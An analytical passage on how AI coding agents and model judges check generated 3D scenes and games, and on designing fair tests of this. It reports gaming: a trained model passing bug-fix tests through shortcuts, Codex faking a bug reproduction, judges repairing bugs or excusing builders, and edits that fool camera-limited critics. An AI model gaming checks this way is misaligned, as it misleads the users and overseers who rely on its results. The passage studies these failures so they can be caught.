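People can judge whether a scene is funny or a walk looks natural without a numerical measure. But an hour of a professional animator's time costs more than Karpathy's whole run. People also overlook things. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on rewarding coding agents in training, mentions that human graders tended to prefer web pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly. Giving the graders a detailed checklist reduced this preference and made them agree with each other more often.

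People rarely praise work that is right. The Qwen researchers had a model label the replies of senior software engineers in 125,528 sessions with a coding assistant. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing, but users who haven't noticed a fault might do the same. An agent therefore shouldn't take a lack of complaints as proof that someone has checked its work.

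A person who only watches what the agent provides can also be misled. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a video in which OpenAI's agent Codex seemed to reproduce a bug. The developer felt that something was off and tried to reproduce the bug by hand. Codex had actually built an artificial browser environment to make the bug appear. It is safest for the judge, human or not, to open the delivered program and take its own screenshots.

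### "Claude of Duty"

Matt Shumer relied on model judges for his browser shooter, Claude of Duty, named after the *Call of Duty* series of war games. According to 新智元's summary of his three-paragraph prompt, he asked for a shooter that looks as good as *Call of Duty*, told the model to divide the work among sub-agents (further copies of the model, each with its own task), and appointed another sub-agent as critic.

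Bayer, who runs the software company Tailor AI, quotes the critic's instructions in English in *Loop Until a Critic Says It's Good*. The critic must check each item visually and be "a really harsh critic". The work continues until every sub-agent is "utterly wowed with the quality compared with the actual game". The critic should compare the two games "side by side blind" and say which looks better. Bayer describes the text as a prompt circulating on LinkedIn and doesn't name Shumer, but it matches the Chinese translation of Shumer's prompt in *Opus 5游戏提示词爆火！24小时复刻3A巨作* (鹭羽, 2026).

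The main agent splits the game into parts and assigns a builder to each. The critic compares the result with the real game and points out the biggest gap, and the builder tries again. Bayer thinks this works because the critic is a separate agent, because it compares the work with something real, and because the loop has no fixed number of rounds. The comparison matters because "make it high quality" gives a critic nothing to measure, and a critic asked only whether something looks good will say yes.

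The browser game can't match *Call of Duty*, so the critic will presumably never approve it. 鹭羽 says the user has to stop the loop. The critic can therefore suggest what to improve next, but it can't determine when the game is finished. The comparison probably isn't very blind either, since a model familiar with *Call of Duty* should recognise it easily.

This method would suit Karpathy's scene less well, because there is no finished version to compare it with. Stills from the films could serve instead, but the critic would reward the scene for resembling the films even where they differ from the text.

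鹭羽 also describes a 24-hour run in which a user called Anshu had Opus 5 improve a three.js space game, *The Long Silence*. Critics compared the game's screenshots with commercial games such as *Starfield*, and Anshu forbade the model to lower the standard. Opus 5 built its own inspection tools, with 17 compulsory checks, automatic screenshots of different scenes and statistics on frame rate and exposure. It still needed help from Anshu, who followed the run by phone and changed its priorities when it spent too long on the planets. Afterwards, Anshu used other Claude sessions to fix rendering faults, so at least some visible problems remained after a day of criticism.

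Shumer doesn't seem to have published what his game cost. 新智元 reports a cost of $423 for an unnamed game, which may or may not be his. No one seems to have run his prompt with and without the critics on the same budget. Kobsik points out that demonstrations like these have no standard tasks or rating scale, and no control over how many attempts each model gets. So the prompt's popularity isn't good evidence that the critics helped.

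Repeating the experiment may now be harder. Parker (2026), in *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games*, reports that Claude declines to recreate a specific existing game, even under a new name. Shumer's prompt asks for the quality of *Call of Duty*, which isn't quite the same as asking for a copy, but Claude might still refuse.

### What the Qwen team measured

*The Verification Horizon* is about training, where the judge's approval is the model's reward. An agent that revises a scene until a critic approves it is doing something similar on a small scale. The model doesn't change, but the scene moves towards what the critic will approve.

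According to *The Verification Horizon*, a judge should be practical to use on a large scale, faithful to what the user wanted and hard to exploit. Tests are easy to run on a large scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts judge faithfully and are hard to exploit, but they are too slow and expensive to judge everything.

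Tests were easier to exploit than this suggests. The Qwen researchers trained a model to fix real bugs from GitHub projects and rewarded it when its fix passed the project's tests. The model sometimes passed by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. In another training run, a monitor recorded the model's commands, file edits and network use, and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. An agent regularly reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three bug-fixing benchmarks.

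| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often, but about two-fifths of its passes involved a shortcut. The improvement from training with the monitor may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because any shortcut the monitor didn't recognise would count as an honest pass.

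The researchers also tested model judges that graded web pages from screenshots and source code. The test covered 671 tasks and eight models, with an average of about 26 checklist items per task. The judges ranked the eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But when comparing two individual pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would give 33% if each comparison could be a win, a loss or a tie.

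Errors on individual pages can cancel out over hundreds of tasks, which is presumably why the overall ranking was so good. That doesn't help someone judging a single scene, so a critic that is useful for choosing between models could still be nearly useless for deciding whether the latest edit improved Bag End.

Telling the judges to be stricter lowered their scores but didn't change how they ranked the models, and their agreement with people on individual pages rose by only one or two percentage points. If this also holds for games, Shumer's demand for a really harsh critic mainly makes the loop run longer.

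For larger programs, the researchers used an agent that could inspect and run the code. They gave it up to four versions of each of 104 projects and checked whether it chose the one that did best on the original project's tests. The agent often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions without noticing that the whole program failed to start. Sometimes it repaired a bug before grading, or made excuses for the builder. Better instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%. With the better instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 70.4% of the time.

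A simple safeguard is to allow the critic to write only its report. If the critic fixes a fault itself, such as the gap behind a window, the fault disappears from the record and the critic then grades its own repair. Singh (2026), a developer, used a read-only reviewer with a written rubric for questions such as whether an animation feels right. The reviewer rejected the builder's work three times, and its most interesting finding was a problem in the test evidence rather than in the code.

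### Looking right only in the pictures

A visual judge can reward a scene that looks right only from the inspected cameras. This can happen because an object's distance from the middle of a perspective picture depends on its sideways distance divided by its depth, so if an agent multiplies both by the same number, the object stays in the same place in the picture.

The earlier window floats half a unit in front of a wall 10 units from the camera, so it appears 122 pixels wide instead of 116. The proper repair is to move it back to the wall. But the agent could also make the window 5% smaller and move it 5% closer to the middle of the view. It would then appear 116 pixels wide and in exactly the right place, but it would still be floating. A critic with only the front view couldn't tell the two repairs apart, except by shadows and lighting.

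The agent can mislead the critic without intending to. If it tries several edits and keeps whichever the critic rates highest, a false repair is as likely to be kept as a real one. Similarly, if the critic sees one still per second, a lantern that is lit only at those moments will appear to stay lit.

The Qwen researchers saw a related effect when they used visual judges as rewards in training. Models wrote longer and longer code because it raised their scores. A judge that operated the page avoided this and led to better results. It planned clicks and key presses, ran them through Playwright and graded frames from the recording along with the code. The researchers then had a model attempt each task four times, used this judge to select the good attempts and trained the model on them. The model's score on a benchmark with human graders rose from 78 to 84. But this judge also works from sampled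 frames, so it could still miss a brief fault.

The best defence is to check the finished scene from camera positions and at moments that the agent did not use while making repairs. If a fault is visible in a fifth of all possible pictures, ten random pictures have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of showing it at least once. If the new pictures look clearly worse than the old ones, the repairs improved the views the agent had been checking more than the rest of the scene.

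The Qwen researchers conclude that judges have to keep changing as models improve. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), from a group at Cambridge, describes a system in which the evaluation gets harder as the agent gets better. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as improvement when the standard changes. For a single scene, the agent can use the same views throughout to compare versions and save some new ones for the final check.

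### What to tell the user

No judge will catch everything, so the user needs to know what the agent checked. A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If the agent looked only at the front of the house and writes "I checked Bag End and the windows look right", most readers will assume it checked all four sides.

Readers have some reason to be careful with Opus 5's own account of its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. The card's honesty tests cover uncritical reporting of flawed results, overconfidence and lazy investigation, all of which could easily affect a report on a 3D scene. These findings don't measure how often Opus 5 overstates its visual checks, but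 a claim that "everything looks correct" shouldn't count for much without a list of what it looked at.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. The record button in the music program switched on and off but captured no sound, so a report that only listed recording as a feature would have misled the user. It is probably worth telling an agent to report anything it couldn't finish.

A good report lists the views, moments and inputs that the agent checked in the final version and those it didn't. It distinguishes what the agent saw from what a script measured, and includes known faults and anything that stopped the agent from finishing. The harness can compile the list of pictures from its own log, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's memory.

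The following report is an invented illustration for a one-minute scene like Karpathy's. It doesn't describe his actual run.

> The scene runs in Chrome on a desktop computer at 1920×1080, with no error messages. I looked at 17 pictures of the final version. Thirteen are from the film's camera, one every five seconds, and four show Bag End from the front, left, right and above. A script also checked positions in every frame. All eight windows touch their walls, and nobody sinks into the ground. Bilbo's feet still slide by up to 0.2 units per step, and the bees are still plain cubes because I ran out of tokens to improve them. I didn't look at the back of the house or at the film between those stills, so I could have missed a flickering light. I can't hear the narration. The pause key works, but I didn't try touch controls, other window sizes or other browsers. The text doesn't describe how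 Bilbo disappeared, so I made him fade away by magic, which you may want to change.

The paragraph about Bilbo's disappearance may be the most useful one, because it presents the user with a decision that no screenshot or test could settle. A report of this length takes roughly as many tokens as one 640×360 picture and costs about a cent at the older Opus prices.

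## What one demonstration can show about a model

Karpathy's scene can also serve as a test of Opus 5, and he partly meant it as one, since he presented it as a successor to an older drawing test. Judging a model is harder than judging a scene because people want to know how the model will handle the next request.

### From a unicorn to Middle-earth

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft had GPT-4 draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams with coordinates. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 had learned only from text at that point, and the researchers took the drawing as evidence of spatial reasoning.

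Willison's pelican test followed in 2024. The whole prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that, much like TikZ, describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. Willison chose a subject so absurd that a model was unlikely to have seen a picture it could copy. Bicycles are also hard to draw, and most people who try from memory draw a frame that wouldn't work. The test costs a few cents, and anyone can judge the result at a glance.

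In the pelican test, the model normally writes the whole drawing without seeing it, so a good pelican shows that a model can place shapes, but not whether it would notice a misplaced one. Karpathy's scene added movement, two hours of work and the chance for the model to check its work through screenshots.

Karpathy argued that the pelican test had nearly stopped being useful because the leading models' drawings had become so similar that choosing between them was often a matter of taste. Some viewers replied that the pelicans still contain obvious mistakes, such as two beaks or both legs on the same side of the bicycle.

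*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Seven models drew every pairing of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. An AI judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as a pedal or the handlebars, on two-thirds of the bicycles, but gave only 5% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. Gross failures had become rare while small ones were still common, so the test can still separate models if someone counts the small mistakes.

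The pelican-on-a-bicycle drawing test was still in use in September. Willison (2026) got a good drawing from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 41 seconds for 5.74 cents, with a correct frame and both feet on the pedals, although the pelican's helmet was misshapen. At the highest effort setting, the same model used up its 128,000 tokens, which cost $1.28, before drawing anything. Opus 5.5 had the same problem.

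### A single run

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different scene each time. One viewer of Karpathy's scene said that ranking models by single runs is like calling one die better than another because it rolled a six.

A single run shows that Opus 5 can make a watchable scene for about $10 and that it can leave the windows floating, but it shows almost nothing about how often either happens. If the only scene has floating windows, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If 10 scenes out of 20 had them, the interval would shrink to between 27% and 73%. We also don't know whether Karpathy made several scenes and posted the best one.

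Side-by-side comparisons are better, but they have the same weakness. Kobsik describes one by atomic.chat, in which four models built three physics scenes, including a tornado crossing a field and a wrecking ball hitting an apartment block. According to atomic.chat, only Opus 5 handled all three convincingly. If the four models were equally good, and each had one attempt at each scene with a 70% chance of success, each model would handle all three scenes 34% of the time (0.7³), and exactly one of the four would do so 39% of the time. A comparison this small can therefore easily produce a clear winner by luck.

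The harness also makes it harder to judge a model from one demonstration. One viewer reported that Opus 5 was the first model to make a playable pinball game from a simple prompt. Earlier models had put a wall across the launch chute or made the flippers turn the wrong way. The viewer added that Opus 5 had worked in a harness, so it had more than one chance to get the table right. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Opus 5 without running the older models in the same harness.

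Someone who will always use the model and harness together doesn't need to separate their effects. Anyone comparing models should use the same harness for each. To study how a model checks its work, it makes more sense to give one model different tools.

### A famous book

Several viewers thought Tolkien was a poor choice because artists and film-makers have depicted Middle-earth for decades, so a model could do well by copying the films. The pelican test is useful because there were few existing pictures to copy.

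The ring at the end of the scene is weaker evidence of this than the turf-covered house. Neither of the novel's first two paragraphs mentions a ring, but the word is in the book's title, so a model that recognised the text, or received the title in the prompt, could have added one without knowing anything else about the plot. Neither the paragraph nor the title describes the house.

The objection is serious if the test is meant to measure imagination. It matters less if the test is meant to measure how well a model places objects, because a memory of the films doesn't include the coordinates of a window in three.js, and Opus 5 got the windows wrong despite all those pictures. The book's fame may even have helped with self-verification, because Opus 5 could compare its screenshots with what it had learned about how Bag End should look. It might do worse with an unfamiliar house.

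A tester can avoid this problem by inventing the subject. For a set of design tests in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) made up a client, a festival of "unhurried technology" called Slow Signal, so that the model would have no famous brand to imitate.

### Practice with three.js

Some viewers also suspected that Anthropic had trained its models to be good at three.js. They had noticed that nearly all the early demonstrations of Claude Fable 5 used it.

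People have also long suspected AI labs of training models to draw pelicans riding bicycles. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that a company would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it with other animals and vehicles. He occasionally ran such checks, but says in a July 2026 post that none was nearly as thorough as Castillo's study.

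Castillo found little sign of such training. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. Because some subjects are harder to draw, Castillo also estimated how much better or worse each company's pelicans, bicycles and pelicans on bicycles were than its other drawings and the subject's difficulty would predict. Only one of these 21 estimates, for bicycles by Gemini 3.5 Flash, was significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

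The estimates are imprecise, with an average margin of about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale. They also compare each company with the average of all seven, so if every company had trained equally on pelicans, the method would have attributed the shared improvement to pelicans being easy.

The direction the pelicans faced is also weak evidence of memorised pictures. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 78% of all the pelicans and 81% of all the animals on bicycles.

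Castillo's method can't detect whether a company trained its model on SVG in general, because all the model's drawings would improve together. The same limit applies to three.js, because a model trained heavily on it would produce good scenes of every kind, and so would a model that was good at programming generally.

One way to tell the difference is to try other graphics software. In Willison's *Pelican on a Bike*, from November 2025, someone asked several models for the same picture in POV-Ray, an older program that renders 3D scenes from text files. Most of the scripts had errors that stopped them from running, and the models that did produce a picture often added an unexplained floating egg. Willison presumes the scripts failed because the models had seen fewer examples of POV-Ray, so practice with a particular language does seem to matter.

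Users report that Claude also works well with Blender, and one used it to make good 3D animations in Python by building the shapes directly from points and surfaces. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the skill isn't confined to three.js. The early demonstrations may have used three.js because it is popular, since its scenes run in a browser and are easy to share.

In any 3D software, the model has to work out that a window belongs on the front of a wall and which way a leg should turn. Practice with three.js mainly helps it write the commands that place and rotate these parts. That practice could still distort a test of how well the model checks its own work, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in three.js has fewer to find.

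### Turning the demonstration into a measurement

The Decoder calls demonstrations like Karpathy's "vibe checks". Researchers could measure how well Opus 5 checks its own work by extending the comparison of screenshots and recordings suggested earlier.

The same model would build scenes under three conditions, with the same total budget (say $10 per run) and otherwise the same harness.

| Condition | What the agent can use |
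|---|---|
| No pictures | Error messages, object positions and its own calculations |
| Stills | The same, plus screenshots of the running scene |
| Recordings | The same, plus videos of the scene, from which it can take any frame |

Comparing the first two rows would show how much seeing the scene helps, and comparing the last two would show how much seeing it move helps. The agent in the stills condition must not be able to pause the scene and step through it, or it could make its own recording one frame at a time.

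Video recording is easy to add. Willison had Opus 5.5 draw a party of dancing parrots, then asked Claude Code for a 15-second video of it. Claude Code wrote a short Playwright script that opened the page, clicked ten times to set off confetti and saved the recording. He wanted the clip for a slide, but an agent could use the same script to check its own scene.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half the scenes contain a certain kind of fault when the agent uses stills, but a fifth do when it has recordings. Each condition would need about 40 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Three conditions would take 120 runs and cost $1,200, slightly less than the combined cost of the 3D game and the bicycle race from the same week.

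The runs should cover several texts, because 40 scenes from one paragraph would show only how the model handles that paragraph. Ten new, unpublished passages with four runs each per condition would work better. Scenes from the same passage tend to share faults, though, so a few more runs may be needed. One passage could describe a house in a hill with a triangular door. If the door comes out round, the model has probably followed its memory of Bag End instead of the text.

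A small trial should come first to catch problems with the wording. Castillo asked for animals on a "plane" and often got an animal standing on a flat surface, because the models treated the word as the geometric term. The image-description software found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings.

The harness should save both the first version that runs and the final version. Suppose one model's scene starts with 12 faults and ends with 6, and another's starts and ends with 4. The second model made the better scene, but only the first improved its work by checking it.

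Even then, the researchers wouldn't know how many faults there were to find. They could solve this by planting faults in 40 finished scenes, moving one window half a unit off its wall and making one lantern flicker for 0.2 seconds in each. The agent would get the ordinary instruction to check and finish the scene, with no hint of the tampering. The researchers should also include scenes with no planted faults, to measure how often the agent "repairs" things that were already right.

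With stills, the agent might find 30 of the 40 windows and 10 of the 40 flickers. If it finds 30 flickers with recordings and still finds 30 windows, Karpathy's explanation is right for this kind of fault. If it still finds only 10 flickers, it had the necessary frames but either didn't open them or didn't notice the change, and the harness's log would show which. Planted faults may be easier to find than a model's own, though, because the model has no mistaken belief that would lead it to dismiss them.

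Finally, blind raters would count the remaining faults. They should see the scenes in random order and not read the agent's report, because it could influence where they look. Two people could judge each scene separately to show how closely they agree.

The same raters should score all three conditions, because judges can differ widely. In *shader benchmark*, coding agents write graphics code for mathematical images, and AI judges score the results out of 500. Three judges gave the same 117 images by Claude Opus 4.7 average scores of 236, 253 and 295. Even unrecognisable images get about 200, so the harshest judge gave the model 12% of the remaining 300 points and the most generous gave it 32%. If one of these two had scored the stills and the other the recordings, the gap between the judges would have looked like a large difference between the conditions.

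### Scenes and games since August

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on the models released since Karpathy's post. Those models make better-looking scenes and games, but that alone doesn't show that they check their work better, since a model that places a window correctly the first time has no mistake to catch.

In October, Willison made a game called Tree Appreciator with Claude Opus 5.5. It shows two computer-generated trees, which the player can rotate to find three small differences. The model produced it from a single prompt in the ordinary Claude chat. Willison found the game delightful and published the transcript, but he doesn't say whether the model looked at its trees before returning the game.

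It was one of four games he had recently made with AI and enjoyed playing, and was clearly better than *Raccoon Heist*, which had bored him. He hadn't expected the models to be good at game design. With one of the four, Battle Drones, he noticed that the game wasn't fun enough and told Opus 5.5 to make it "a LOT more fun". The model did so, but it didn't have to find the problem itself.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and within a week the Polish web developer Maksymilian Dendura had used it to make an underwater world, Abyssal Garden. Hashimoto (2026) reports in *「たった97KB」のリアル海底3Dデモが大注目浴びる。小ささの秘訣は“全部その場で作る”こと* that visitors can move freely among rocks, seaweed and fish, and occasionally meet a manta ray. The program is a single 97-kilobyte file. Tom's Hardware reports that Dendura's prompt was 40 lines long. The model therefore probably had much more guidance than a paragraph of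 Tolkien provides.

There doesn't seem to be a public account of how Fable checked this scene. The subject is also easier to animate convincingly, because fish have no feet that could slide along the ground and few visitors know exactly how seaweed should move.

Zieminski's tests, from the day Fable 5.2 was released, suggest that the limit Karpathy described still applied. Zieminski gave the model seven design tasks, three of them with movement, in Claude without plugins or design tools. Zieminski reports that the model wrote coordinates without seeing the result, and that sending back one screenshot fixed most of the problems. In the first version of a logo, for example, a thick line hid a label. For animation, Zieminski found that Fable "cannot watch motion" and reviews stills, and recommends asking it for a strip of frames.

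*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) gives the clearest account of a newer model checking its own work. Toumbourou's young nephew had designed a fighting game with twelve villains and his family as the heroes. A version from June, made mostly with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. Toumbourou then gave Fable 5.2 the nephew's drawings, asked for one of the best games it could make, and left it to work overnight. The prompt didn't mention testing.

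By morning, the model had rewritten most of the game. According to its record of the work, it wrote a bot to play the game, ran the bot through all twelve stages in a headless browser and checked the screenshots for problems. Karpathy had complained that models can't easily play what they build, and a bot is a sensible way around that. But the model still relied on screenshots, and Toumbourou doesn't say how many faults it found or missed. The game was also made of flat pictures from an image generator, so it couldn't have 3D errors such as a window floating away from a wall.

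The family played it that day and loved it. Their first complaint was that the older nephew's character had no smashing move like the Hulk's, a problem the bot could hardly have reported.
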